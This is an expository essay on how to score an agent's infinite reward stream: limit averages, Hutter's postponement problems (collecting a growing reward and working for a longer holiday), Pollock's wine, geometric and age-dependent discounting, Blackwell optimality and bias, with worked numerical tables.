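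*The Complexity of Multi-Mean-Payoff and Multi-Energy Games* (Velner, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2012) gives an example where growing runs are useful. An agent divides its time between two jobs, each with its own running average. A step on a job earns 2 for that job, and changing jobs takes a step that earns nothing. If the agent alternates between the jobs in runs of 100 steps, both averages tend to about 0.99. If it slowly lengthens its runs, the share of time spent changing jobs tends to zero and both averages tend to 1, which no policy with runs of fixed length can achieve. But if the runs grow fast enough, each average has an upper limit of 2, as if the agent worked full-time on both jobs. This overstates the agent's performance, since the two averages never add up to more than 2.

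The upper limit is useful as a modest goal for an agent that has to learn how its environment works. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, consider agents that only need to come as close as desired to the best possible average infinitely often. They show that, for any list of candidate environments, some policy achieves this in every one, provided that no finite series of mistakes puts the best upper limit out of reach. Their theorem for the ordinary limit requires more, namely that after k bad steps the agent can recover with a further loss that is small compared with k.

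### Does the lower limit help?

Majeed believes that the lower limit should extend the undiscounted approach to a few more environments, but doesn't identify any and is unsure whether this limit ranks policies meaningfully.

This doubt seems justified, because the lower limit depends only on the low points of the running average. An agent that always earns 0.34 ranks above the agent with doubling runs, whose lower limit is 1/3. Yet the constant agent has the higher running average at only about 2 per cent of the steps in each cycle of zeros and ones. The upper limit depends only on the high points, so it ranks the agent with doubling runs above one that always earns 0.66, although the agent with doubling runs has the higher running average at only about 2 per cent of the steps.

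The ranking can also depend on what else the owner has. Suppose one machine produces the doubling record, and a mirror-image machine earns 1 whenever the first earns 0. Each has a lower limit of 1/3, so a steady machine that earns 0.34 ranks above either. But if the owner already has the mirror-image machine, adding the doubling machine gives a total of exactly 1 at every step, while adding the steady machine gives a lower limit of only about 0.67. This reversal makes sense for a pessimist, because the two swinging machines together have the same average whenever the run ends. The owner therefore cannot decide which machine to add by comparing the machines' separate lower limits.

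Nakamura derives the limit average from five conditions, but they don't determine how to score a record that has no limit average. The lower limit, the upper limit and any weighted mean of the two satisfy all five, so the doubling record could get any score from 1/3 to 2/3. Nakamura also considers a stronger condition, that adding the same record to both sides of a comparison never changes the ranking. The machine example shows that the lower limit fails this test, and the upper limit fails a similar one. Some scoring rules satisfy the stronger condition, and they agree with the limit average wherever it exists. But the proof that such rules exist uses the Hahn–Banach theorem, which gives no formula for computing them.

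In practice an agent's memory limits the problem, because the agent has to count to ever larger numbers to keep lengthening its runs. Venel and Ziliotto note that the lower and upper limits coincide for agents with finite memory in the finite environments they study. A computer with a fixed amount of memory therefore always has a limit average in such an environment. Unlimited memory brings no real advantage there under the lower limit, since an agent with finite memory can come as close as desired to the best possible score. The choice between the two limits matters for idealised agents with unlimited memory, and for environments in which the whole history can affect the next reward, the kind Hutter and Majeed want their theory to cover.

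## An agent that always gains by waiting longer

The cases so far involved ranking agents whose reward records were fixed. In Hutter's two postponement problems, an agent must choose how long to wait. It can always do better by waiting a little longer, but if it keeps waiting for this reason, it never earns anything.

### A single reward that grows with time

The simpler problem comes from Hutter's 2006 article. The agent can wait or collect, but it can collect only once. If it collects at step k, it gets a reward of (k − 1)/k at that step and nothing at any other step.

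| Step at which the agent collects | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0 |

An agent with a lifetime of m steps should collect at step m, its last. As m grows, the best time to collect gets later. In the limit, the agent waits forever and earns 0, although it could have earned a reward arbitrarily close to 1.

The limit average is 0 for every policy, so it gives the agent no reason to wait. Hutter doesn't calculate it for each policy, but it follows from the fact that every policy earns less than 1 in total, which keeps its average reward after m steps below 1/m. Collecting 0.99 at step 100 therefore scores the same as never collecting. In the same way, the limit average gives equal scores to an agent that idles for a million steps and one that never idles, but here the loss it ignores is everything the agent could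 ever earn.

Comparing total rewards breaks the tie but still doesn't produce a best policy. The catching-up criterion, which favours a record whose total stays ahead from some step on, handles the idling agent correctly. Here it ranks never collecting last, level with collecting at step 1, because collecting at any later step gives a higher total. But it also ranks collecting at step 101 above collecting at step 100, step 102 above step 101, and so on, so for every policy there is a better one.

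### Working for a longer holiday

In the holiday problem from Hutter's 2003 article, an agent that works for n days in a row can then take about n² days of holiday. Each day of holiday gives a reward of 1, and each day of work gives 0.

If the agent has 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 and rest for 100. To see why, suppose that w of the 110 days bring no reward. Even if the agent works on all w days, it earns at most w² days of holiday, and it earns that many only if it works them in a single run (two runs of 5 days earn 25 days off each, or 50 in total, while one run of 10 earns 100). So w + w² must be at least 110, which means that w must be at least 10. In general, an agent with m days should work for s days, where s + s² = m, rounding s up if it is not a whole number.

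| Lifetime in days | 6 | 110 | 10,100 | 1,001,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days of work | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Days of holiday | 4 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Average reward | 0.667 | 0.909 | 0.990 | 0.999 |

Taking several short holidays is worse. An agent that keeps working for 2 days and resting for 4 earns only 72 in 110 days.

Day 11 is a holiday in the plan for 110 days but a working day in the plan for 10,100. The best plan has the agent work on day t whenever the lifetime is at least t + t² days. As the lifetime grows, the plans therefore approach that of the "lazy" immortal agent, which works every day. Hutter calls this "obviously the worst possible behavior".

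### The limit average gets the holiday problem right

An agent that works forever has a limit average of 0, so working forever is not the best plan by this measure. Even alternating 2 days of work with 4 of rest gives a limit average of 2/3. Repeating the 110-day plan forever gives 10/11, or about 0.91.

The agent can do better still by lengthening its stretches of work and rest. Suppose it works for n days and then rests for n² days, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Hutter doesn't consider this policy. After N rounds the agent has worked for N(N + 1)/2 days and rested for N(N + 1)(2N + 1)/6 days, so its running average is (2N + 1)/(2N + 4).

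| Rounds completed | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days of work | 1 | 55 | 5,050 | 500,500 |
| Days of holiday | 1 | 385 | 338,350 | 333,833,500 |
| Running average | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.985 | 0.9985 |

The average dips whenever the agent goes back to work. But round N adds only N working days to a history of roughly N³/3 days, so the dips shrink to zero and the limit average is 1. No policy can do better, because no reward is higher than 1.

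In the holiday problem, it is a mistake to find the best plan for each finite lifetime and then follow the plan that those plans approach as the lifetime grows. The averages of the finite plans approach 1, the best possible value, but the plan they approach has an average of 0. The fault isn't indifference, because the limit average separates the worst policy from the best by the widest possible margin.

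Hutter tried this method because the limit average may not exist in the general environments he wants to cover, whereas a limiting plan always does. At each step, there is a best action for a lifetime of m, of m + 1, of m + 2 and so on. If the agent has only finitely many actions, at least one of them must be best for infinitely many of these lifetimes, and the agent takes such an action. The construction needs no parameters, and Hutter calls the resulting model "mathematically elegant". But each action is best only as part of a plan that brings reward later, and in the holiday problem the agent never reaches the part that brings the reward.

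No endless policy can match the best finite plan at every date, because an agent cannot follow the best plans for different dates at once. In the best plan for 110 days, the holiday starts on day 11, but in the best plan for 10,100 days it starts on day 101. After 440 days, the agent with growing stretches has earned 385. An agent that knew it would stop on that day could have earned 419 by working for 21 days and resting for the other 419.

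### Why a best policy need not exist

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) use the single-reward problem to warn that some ways of scoring an agent leave it with no optimal policy. They write that the agent should collect the reward eventually, but that collecting it one step later is always better. They attribute this to a lack of continuity.

Continuity here means that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same score. Collecting at step 1,000 agrees with never collecting for the first 999 steps, and collecting at step one million agrees with it for the first 999,999. As the wait grows, these policies converge to never collecting, and their total rewards, 0.999 and 0.999999 in these two cases, converge to 1. But never collecting earns a total of 0, so the score is not continuous.

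If the score is continuous and there are finitely many possible actions and observations, a best policy must exist. For a deterministic environment, the argument starts with a sequence of policies whose scores come arbitrarily close to the highest level that any policy can approach.

1. Infinitely many policies on the list must share the same first action, because there are only finitely many actions to choose from. Keep those and discard the rest.
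2. Of the ones that are left, infinitely many must share the same second action. Keep those, and continue in the same way for every later step.
3. The chosen actions form a policy that agrees with policies on the list for as long as one likes. By continuity, its score must equal the level that their scores approach.

Applied to the single-reward problem, the first two parts still work, but the policy they produce is to wait forever. Only the last part fails. Hutter's limiting plan exists for much the same reason, and it too comes with no guarantee of a good score unless the score is continuous. (A discounted sum is continuous, because a late disagreement carries little weight.)

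A best policy can also exist when the limit average is not continuous. In the holiday problem, a policy that repeats n days of work and then n² days of rest forever has a limit average of n/(n + 1). This average rises towards 1 as n grows, but the policies converge to endless work, which has a limit average of 0. The limit average is therefore not continuous, yet the policy with growing stretches attains the best possible value. The holiday problem has a best policy because the agent can go back to work after a holiday, whereas collecting the reward in the single-reward problem ends the game.

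### Pollock's wine

Philosophers have discussed the same difficulty since at least 1983, when John Pollock published *How Do You Maximize Expectation Value?* in the journal *Noûs*. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes the puzzle, which concerns a bottle of EverBetter Wine that "continues to get better forever". Whatever day the owner picks to drink it, the next would have been better, but an owner who always waits never drinks the wine.

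One reply is that the owner can't choose rationally at all. In *How to Think About Satisficing*, Tucker attributes this view to Roy Sorensen, who holds that any choice is irrational if there is no best option. Tucker's example is a genie who grants whatever level of well-being a person asks for. Many philosophers, including Pollock, David Schmidtz, Michael Slote and Bruce Langtry, think it obvious that the person can rationally settle for some arbitrarily high level.

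The second view seems more useful. If every choice is irrational, then drinking the wine after fifty years and never drinking it are both irrational, but a designer still has to choose between agents that do one or the other. Someone could accept Sorensen's verdict and still rank drinking the wine after fifty years far above never drinking it.

Tucker also distinguishes satisficing from picking a high level because no highest one exists. A person who satisfices, in Tucker's sense, aims only at what is good enough, with no further aim, whereas someone who picks a high level for the other reason still wants as much as possible. An agent that collects at step 100 may therefore still want as much reward as it can get.

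But the genie asks for one choice from infinitely many options, while the owner of the wine chooses between two options every day. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001) treats the repeated choice as a separate puzzle, in which an agent can produce one unit of value now or postpone, then produce two units or postpone again, and so on. An agent that takes the better option every time postpones forever, and letting it name a high number doesn't help much if it can change that number the next day.

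### Settling for nearly the best

In the single-reward problem, the rewards stay below 1, so one can ask for a policy that earns within a small margin of 1. With a margin of 0.01, any policy that collects at step 100 or later qualifies. With a margin of 0.001, the agent has to wait until step 1,000. A policy that never collects earns 0, so it doesn't qualify.

This works only if the designer judges whole policies. Suppose the rule instead applies to each step, and allows the agent to collect whenever the reward is within 0.01 of 1. From step 100 on, the agent may collect, but it may also wait, because the reward will be even closer to 1 at the next step. An agent can therefore wait forever without breaking the rule. The entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same gap in theories that require only a good enough result. If producing n units is good enough, then postponing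 is good enough too, because the agent will be able to produce more than n units later.

The entry proposes judging strategies instead of single acts, so that every strategy that eventually produces at least n units is permissible and endless postponement is not. It describes this as probably the only solution, but one that raises the question of whether the rightness of an act depends on the act's own consequences. A designer can avoid the problem by having the agent collect as soon as the reward reaches 0.99. The agent then collects at step 100 even though waiting longer would give a slightly larger reward, and only the rule as a whole justifies that choice.

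Accepting any strategy within some margin of the best doesn't help when rewards have no upper limit. In the encyclopedia's example, the agent can produce any number of units, so no strategy comes close to the best, and the designer has to specify how many are enough. The quality of Pollock's wine may or may not have a limit. If it levels off, the owner can drink the wine once it has nearly stopped improving, but that time never comes if the wine improves by the same amount every year.

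In Hutter's problem, choosing a margin has the same effect as choosing a lifetime. An agent that stops waiting as soon as it is within 0.01 of the best collects at step 100, as it would if its lifetime were 100 steps. But a margin is often easier to choose, because people may know how much reward they are willing to give up without knowing how long the agent will run.

### Fixing a lifetime

Both problems disappear if the agent has a known last step. Hutter says that for a finite lifetime, the long stretch of work before the holiday is exactly what one wants.

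If the lifetime is only a guess, guessing too high can lose the agent a lot of reward. An agent that expects to run for 10,100 days works for the first 100. If its owner switches it off at the end of day 100, it has earned nothing, while an agent that planned for 110 days has already earned 90. Hutter notes that people often don't want to wait longer for marginally better results. In the single-reward problem, raising the lifetime from 100 to 1,000 delays the reward by 900 steps and increases it by 0.009.

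In the holiday problem, the choice of lifetime matters a great deal, even when the lifetime is long enough to seem practically infinite. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, suggests 2 to the power 65,536 as an example of a large but simple choice, and leaves open whether the exact choice matters much. An agent with that lifetime works for about 2 to the power 32,768 days, a number with 9,865 digits, before its first holiday, so no observer could tell it apart from an agent that works forever.

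### A horizon that moves

An agent can also look a fixed number of steps ahead and replan at every step. Chess programs work this way because they can't search to the end of the game. Hutter points out that this can make an agent keep changing its plans.

Suppose the agent in the single-reward problem considers only the present step and the next one. At step 10 it can collect 9/10 now or 10/11 at step 11. The later reward is higher, so it plans to wait once and then collect. But at step 11 it can collect 10/11 or wait for 11/12, so it waits again. The gain from waiting at step k is 1/(k(k + 1)), which is about 0.009 at step 10 and 0.0001 at step 100. Because this gain is always positive, the agent keeps waiting and never collects. An agent that looks 1,000 steps ahead never collects either, because at each step it plans to collect 1,000 steps later.

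The holiday problem turns out differently, although Hutter doesn't discuss moving horizons there. Suppose the agent looks 100 days ahead, counting the present day. After 9 days of work it has earned 81 days of rest, which is less than its horizon, so it works one more day. After 10 days it has earned 100, enough for a reward on every day within its horizon. It would only lose one of those rewards by working another day, so it starts its holiday. It takes all or nearly all of the 100 days before it goes back to work, and its long-run average is about 0.9.

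In the holiday problem, the agent eventually stops gaining by waiting longer within the horizon, while in the single-reward problem it always gains. A moving horizon therefore solves only some postponement problems, and one has to know the environment to tell which.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a proposed remedy for agents that keep revising their plans. Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen hold, in different forms, that a rational agent sometimes sticks to a plan even when its present preferences favour a change. With a horizon of two steps, an agent that made a plan at step 10 and kept to it would collect 10/11 at step 11. But this view doesn't explain why the agent should make its plan at step 10 and not at step 1,000. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman think a plan may not be necessary. On their view, someone who is surfing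 the web before writing a memo only has to stop in good time, at some moment when one more second would have done no harm.

The encyclopedia's best-known example is Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who wears a device that delivers an electric current. Each week he can raise the current by one setting, an increase too small to feel, and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently return to a lower setting. He always prefers the next setting to the present one, yet he would rather be at setting 0 than at setting 1,000, where he is in agony. This resembles Hutter's problem but has a different cause. The self-torturer's preferences are circular, so he ends up badly off even though the device has a last setting. Hutter's agent has consistent preferences. It prefers collecting at each step to collecting at the one before, and it ranks never collecting last. It would do well if there were a last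 step.

### Hutter's conjecture

Hutter suspected that the problem arises only in unusual environments, such as the holiday problem, where today's reward can depend on what the agent did a very long time ago. He conjectured in 2000 and again in 2003 that planning without a last step leads to correct behaviour in "weakly separable" environments. The conjecture is about AIXI, his idealised learning agent, which considers every computable environment that fits its experience and gives more weight to simpler ones. Hutter expects AIXI to discover the holiday rule by trial and error and then make the same mistake as an agent that knew the rule from the start.

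"Weakly separable" is a loose label for several conditions. One is that AIXI's share of wrong decisions eventually tends to zero. Another is that the environment is "farsighted", which means that the best action at each step stops changing once the lifetime is long enough. The holiday problem is farsighted, since the best action on day t is to work for every lifetime of at least t + t² days. The single-reward problem is too, because waiting is best at every step except the last. The conjecture can therefore be true only if weak separability requires more than farsightedness, and Hutter himself mentions a farsighted environment in which the limit makes no sense. Hutter says he uses the term "weakly separable" in a qualitative sense, so the conjecture isn't yet precise enough to prove or refute.

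The 2000 version of the conjecture adds that the best action may converge as the lifetime grows. But the same paper gives a separate reason for doubt. Hutter's proof that AIXI's predictions become accurate covers only periods that are short compared with the agent's experience so far, and an agent that plans for an endless future always looks further ahead than that. Hutter hopes that rewards in the distant future will act like random noise and have less and less influence on the present choice. He says this can be proved for environments that consist of independent episodes.

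The conjecture seems unsettled. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) do not address it. They let AIXI pursue many goals other than reward, but they require the score to be continuous, which guarantees that a best policy exists and rules out the single-reward problem.

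## A small reward soon or a large one later: discounting instead of averaging

The standard remedy for endless waiting, according to Hutter, is geometric discounting. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a fixed discount factor γ (gamma), which is at least 0 and less than 1. Counted from step 1, the score of a reward record is

(1 − γ) × (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …)

The weights in the second bracket add up to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying by 1 − γ keeps the score on the same scale as the rewards. An agent that earns 0.8 at every step scores 0.8 for any discount factor.

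### How far ahead a discounted agent looks

Geometric discounting still gives the agent a lifetime in effect, because rewards beyond a certain distance hardly count. Hutter calls the apparent lack of a lifetime "an illusion". Rewards after the first h steps carry a share γʰ of the total weight. The effective horizon is the smallest h for which this share is a half or less, which is ln 2 / ln(1/γ), rounded up.

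| Discount factor | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon in steps | 7 | 14 | 69 | 693 |
| Average lifetime, 1/(1 − γ) | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |

The last row is based on another interpretation of the discount factor, in which the run ends for good with probability 1 − γ after every step. The agent gets the first reward for certain, the second with probability γ, the third with probability γ², and so on, so its expected total reward equals the discounted sum. Dewanto and Gallagher give this identity for Markov decision processes. With a factor of 0.99, the run lasts 100 steps on average and has about an even chance of getting past step 69, so the effective horizon is the median lifetime.

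If a robot really faces such a risk, its environment determines the discount factor. A constant factor fits badly, though, if the risk depends on what the agent does, as when a robot is more likely to break near a cliff than indoors. The environment also determines the factor if rewards are sums of money that could earn interest (a factor of 0.95 per year corresponds to an interest rate of about 5.3 per cent). Dewanto and Gallagher call the factor "artificial" when nothing in the environment determines it and the designer has to pick one.

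### An end to waiting

If an agent idles for the first N steps and then earns a constant reward, the delay multiplies its score by γᴺ. If agent A always earns 0.8 per step and agent B does the same after idling for a million steps, B's score is practically zero with a discount factor γ of 0.99. Even with a factor of 0.999999, B scores only 0.29.

Discounting also ends the wait in the one-off problem, where collecting at step k earns (k − 1)/k. At step k, the agent compares that reward with k/(k + 1) one step later, which it multiplies by γ. Waiting is better if

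γ × k/(k + 1) > (k − 1)/k

which simplifies to k < 1/√(1 − γ). With a factor of 0.9, the right-hand side is 3.16, so the agent waits at steps 1, 2 and 3 and collects at step 4.

| Discount factor | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.99999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best step to collect | 4 | 32 | 317 |
| Reward collected | 0.75 | 0.969 | 0.997 |

Whenever the agent compares collecting now with waiting, it gets the same answer, so it has no reason to change its plan. In the holiday problem, n days of work earn n² days of rest. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 does best to work for 11 days, rest for 121 and start again.

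But as the factor approaches 1, the best step at which to collect gets later without limit. If a designer tries to avoid choosing a factor by taking the limit of the best policies, the result is the agent that never collects. Hutter concludes that one may have to fix a factor below 1 in advance, and asks "but how?"

### Taking the smaller reward forever

An agent whose discount factor is too low can miss out on much of the reward available to it. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) describe an agent that keeps returning to a state with two choices. Going left earns 1 at once, and going right earns 2 after five steps. Suppose the agent returns to the choice after five steps either way.

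An agent that always goes left receives the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, and so on, for a limit average of 0.2. An agent that always goes right receives 2 at every fifth step, for a limit average of 0.4. Both loops take equally long, so an agent with discount factor γ only has to compare 1 with 2γ⁴. It goes right if γ is above about 0.841, the value at which a reward's weight halves over the four extra steps before the larger reward arrives.

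With a factor of 0.8, the agent goes left every time. After 1,000 steps it has earned 200 instead of 400, and the gap grows without bound, whereas Agent B's idle start loses a fixed 800,000 in reward. The limit average is unaffected by B's loss, but maximizing it gives the correct choice in the two-choice problem.

Raising the factor to 0.9 solves this version but not a longer one. If each loop takes 101 steps and the reward of 2 comes on the last of them, the agent goes right only if its factor is above 0.993. Whatever factor the designer chooses, the agent will take the smaller reward if the loops are long enough. Hutter makes the same point with games, noting that a horizon of five steps is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

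Every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has a threshold discount factor below 1, above which the best discounted policy also maximises the limit average (such a policy is Blackwell optimal). But the threshold differs between problems and may be arbitrarily close to 1, as Naik (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward*. Dewanto and Gallagher add that it is hard to find even with complete knowledge of the environment. In one of their experiments, on a small navigation task, it was about 0.83. They also report that raising a discount factor that is below the threshold does not always reduce the resulting loss.

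Setting the discount factor γ very close to 1 to be safe makes learning slow. A standard way to compute discounted values is to update the estimates for all states repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. This guarantees that the error falls to a tenth of its original size within 22 rounds when γ is 0.9, 230 rounds when it is 0.99, and 2,302 rounds when it is 0.999.

### Is a discounted sum a goal at all?

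Naik, Shariff and their co-authors have a deeper objection, which applies to agents that use function approximation. Such an agent faces too many states to list in a table, so it computes its actions with a compact formula, such as a neural network. The formula usually can't represent every possible policy.

Under the usual definition, a policy is optimal if its discounted score is at least as high as any other policy's from every state. An agent that uses a table always has such a policy available, but one that uses a compact formula often does not. Suppose the environment alternates between states X and Y whatever the agent does, and the agent's formula treats the two states alike. Action a earns 1 in X and 0 in Y, while action b earns 0 in X and 0.95 in Y.

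| Policy | Discounted score from X (factor 0.9) | Discounted score from Y | Limit average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0.526 | 0.474 | 0.5 |
| Always b | 0.450 | 0.500 | 0.475 |

"Always a" is the better policy from X, and "always b" is better from Y. Any random mixture of the two actions scores below "always a" from X and below "always b" from Y. The limit average, however, ranks "always a" first from either state. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation in Continuing Tasks* (Descause, 2019) retells a similar example that Singh and co-authors published in 1994.

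The obvious reply is to pick a starting state and compare the scores from there. Dewanto and Gallagher describe policy gradient methods, a family of learning methods that do this with an average over the possible starting states. This gives a definite objective, so the title of the 2019 paper is too strong. The paper considers this reply but rejects the objective as wrong for a task that never ends, because it gives "undue importance" to the early part of the agent's life even though the agent may never see its starting state again.

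That is the opposite of Majeed's complaint. Someone who thinks the limit average is unfair to agent A wants early rewards to count, and they do when scoring from the start. Whether the extra weight on early steps is a fault or the purpose of discounting depends on whether the designer cares about early performance.

Another option is to average the discounted scores over the states, weighting each state by how often the agent visits it. In the example, the agent spends half its time in each state, so "always a" gets (0.526 + 0.474)/2 = 0.5 and "always b" gets 0.475, the same as their limit averages. Naik and colleagues show that this holds for every discount factor. If the first state is drawn at random from the agent's long-run mix of states, the expected reward is the same at every step, so the weights on the steps don't matter. This averaging settles the ranking, but only by removing the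 effect of discounting, and it ties A and B again.

### What remains of the dispute

Later experiments have found a less dramatic difference than the 2019 title suggests. Descause compared discounting with average reward on three endless tasks, including a queue for servers and a factory that needs maintenance. Methods based on average reward did better with simple formulas, but the two did about equally well with sufficiently complex neural networks. Descause first suspected that discounting does worse when the agent can't tell states apart, as in the example with X and Y. Further tests did not support this and suggested instead that the average-reward values are simpler to approximate.

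*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) also simplifies discounted values, by subtracting the average reward from every reward. In one example, a cycle of three states pays 3 at one step and nothing at the other two. Without the multiplier 1 − γ in front, the discounted sum from the best state is 11.07 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 101.01 for 0.99. Most of this is a constant, 10 or 100, that all states share and that doesn't affect which action to choose. Subtracting the average reward of 1 removes the constant and leaves sums of 1.07 and 1.01. The learning method then doesn't have to estimate a huge constant accurately before it can detect small differences, and it can use discount factors very close to 1 without losing performance. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested a version of this on simulated robots and reports an average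 improvement of 10.76 per cent in reward per step.

In this later work, the average is the goal and the discount factor is only a setting of the learning method. The two sides now disagree much less about which algorithms to use. But the limit average is unaffected by an idle start, and a designer who adopts this view can't use the discount factor to favor a good opening, because it isn't part of the goal.

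### A horizon that grows with age

Hutter keeps discounting as part of the goal but gives up the fixed factor. Each step k gets its own positive weight γₖ, and the weights must have a finite sum. The score from step k onwards is

V(k) = (γₖrₖ + γₖ₊₁rₖ₊₁ + …) / (γₖ + γₖ₊₁ + …)

Hutter recommends weights that fall with the square of the step number, such as 1/(k(k + 1)). Because each weight equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the weights from step k onwards add up to 1/k. After another k steps, the remaining weight is 1/(2k), half as much. The effective horizon therefore equals the agent's age, 10 steps at step 10 and 1,000 at step 1,000. Hutter finds this appealing because nobody has to choose a time scale, and because people aged k seldom seem to plan more than about k years ahead.

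The agent keeps to its plans even though its horizon changes, because each reward's weight depends only on the step at which it arrives. Suppose that at step 10 the agent can take a reward of 0.5 at once or wait for a reward of 1 at step 12. Hutter's weights for those steps are 1/110 and 1/156, so the agent prefers to wait, both when it plans ahead at step 1 and when it reaches step 10. Suppose instead that the weights started again from 1/2 at the agent's current step. At step 1 they would still be 1/110 and 1/156, so the agent would plan to wait. At step 10 they would be 1/2 and 1/12, so it would take the 0.5. Weights that restart in this way give consistent plans only if they are geometric.

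In the two-choice problem the growing horizon works well. The agent chooses at steps 1, 6, 11 and so on. Going left at step k is worth 1/(k(k + 1)), and going right is worth 2/((k + 4)(k + 5)). The agent therefore goes left at steps 1 and 6, and right from step 11 onwards. The two poor choices reduce its total reward by 2, but its limit average is still the best possible. With longer loops, the agent takes longer to switch to going right, but it always does so eventually.

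The drawback is that an agent with these weights is very impatient at the beginning. In the one-off problem, it collects at step 2 for a reward of only 0.5. If it had already lived for 1,000 steps before meeting the problem, it would wait until the 23rd step and get 0.957.

Idling at the start also lowers the score sharply under these weights. After N steps, only 1/(N + 1) of the total weight remains, so an agent that idles for N steps and then earns a constant reward scores 1/(N + 1) of what it would have scored by earning that reward from step 1.

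| Idle steps | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the score left, weights 1/(k(k + 1)) | 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 |
| Share left, geometric with factor 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.366 | 0.00004 |

A single idle step halves the score. That penalty seems far too large for an agent that will run for years, and there is no obvious reason why the first step should count as much as all the others together. A geometric factor of 0.99 penalizes short delays much less and very long ones more.

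### When averaging and discounting agree

In his main results, Hutter compares the limit average with the limiting discounted value, the level that V(k) approaches as scoring starts at later and later steps. He assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the weights never increase. His conditions for relating the two values depend on the ratio of kγₖ to the total weight from step k onwards, which roughly compares the agent's age with its horizon.

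- If the ratio stays bounded, so that the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, then whenever the limit average exists, the limiting discounted value exists too and equals it.
- If the inverse of the ratio stays bounded, so that the horizon grows at most in proportion to age, then whenever the limiting discounted value exists, the limit average exists too and equals it.
- Whatever the horizon does, the two are equal if both exist.

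| Weights | Effective horizon at step k | Does a limit average guarantee a discounted limit? | Does a discounted limit guarantee a limit average? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | constant | no | yes |
| 1/(k(k + 1)) | k | yes | yes |
| 1/(k ln² k) | about k² | yes | no |

To prove the first result, Hutter cuts the weights into horizontal slices. Each slice gives equal weight to every step from k to some later step j, so V(k) is a mixture of plain averages. These averages are close to the limit average over long stretches but may not be over short ones, so the short slices must not carry too much weight. If every running average from step k − 1 onwards is within ε of the limit average, V(k) is within (1 + 2c)ε of it, where c is the ratio at step k. For the weights 1/(k(k + 1)), the ratio is k/(k + 1), so the error stays below 3ε. For geometric weights, the ratio is (1 − γ)k, which grows without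 bound, so the argument fails.

The result also fails for geometric discounting. The record 1, 0, 1, 0, … has a limit average of 1/2, but with a geometric factor of 0.9 its discounted score alternates between 0.526 from odd steps and 0.474 from even ones. If the runs of ones and zeros have lengths 1, 2, 3, 4, …, the limit average is still 1/2, but the discounted score swings almost all the way between 0 and 1 because the later runs are much longer than the horizon. Conversely, a record whose runs keep doubling in length has no limit average, but with the weights 1/(k ln² k) its discounted score settles at 1/2 because the horizon covers more and more runs. Hutter also proves that neither condition can be weakened. For any never-increasing weights that violate one of them, some record has one limit but not the other.

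The requirement that weights never increase also matters. If the weights are zero at every odd step, the record 1, 0, 1, 0, … has a discounted score of 0 from every step, even though its limit average is 1/2. Smoothness cannot replace this requirement, since Hutter constructs weights that rise and fall gently in ever longer waves and give a limiting discounted value of about 0.18 to a record whose limit average is 1/2.

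### Discounting works only from an early step

The theorems show that discount weights alone do little about laziness. A and B have identical records from step 1,000,001 onwards, so every discounted score that starts at or after that step is 0.8 for both. Their limiting discounted values are also 0.8, the same as their limit averages. Discounting ranks A above B only if scoring starts before B's idle stretch ends.

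The same applies to later idling. If an agent that otherwise earns 0.8 idles from step 1,001 to step 2,000, then with a discount factor of 0.99 its score measured from step 1 falls by only about 0.00003, but its score measured from step 1,001 falls nearly to zero.

Discounting works better for choosing the best policy than for grading imperfect ones. Every step has positive weight, so a policy that gives up reward at any step without gaining anything in return can't have the highest score from step 1. The loss may be far too small for an evaluator to measure, but an agent that could maximise the score exactly would avoid it.

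### Why Majeed still prefers discounting

Majeed gives laziness as one of several reasons for discounting, but writes that discounting is the preferred choice "primarily for its good convergence properties". Dewanto and Gallagher explain that the discount factor guarantees that errors shrink with each round of updates, while the basic version of the same method for average reward may never converge. Another of Majeed's reasons is that bounded rewards always have a finite discounted sum, so discounting works without the recoverable environments that the limit average usually needs.

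These are mostly reasons of convenience, and they would apply even if no agent were ever lazy. Majeed also acknowledges many examples in which discounting does not lead to optimal behaviour, and cites the 2019 paper with the two-choice problem. Both approaches have merits and faults, and Majeed describes the search for the best definition of return as "still unsettled".

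## Two policies with the same average and different starts

In Markov decision processes, the bias can break ties between agents with the same limit average. The bias is the total reward an agent gains or loses relative to its own limit average. Some agents have the same bias too, and researchers have added further numbers to break those ties.

### The bias of a policy

An agent can take either of two routes to a job that gives a reward of 1 at every step. The short route takes one step without reward, and the long route takes three. The reward sequences are 0, 1, 1, 1, … and 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, …, and both have a limit average of 1.

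A policy's bias is the sum, over all steps, of its reward minus its limit average. For the short route, this difference is −1 at the first step and 0 afterwards, so its bias is −1. The long route has a bias of −3, so the short route leads by 2 in total reward from step 3 onwards. An agent that always earns 0.8 has a bias of 0, and one that idles for a million steps before earning 0.8 has a bias of −800,000.

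The bias depends on the starting state. Halfway along the long route, with two unpaid steps still to go, it is −2.

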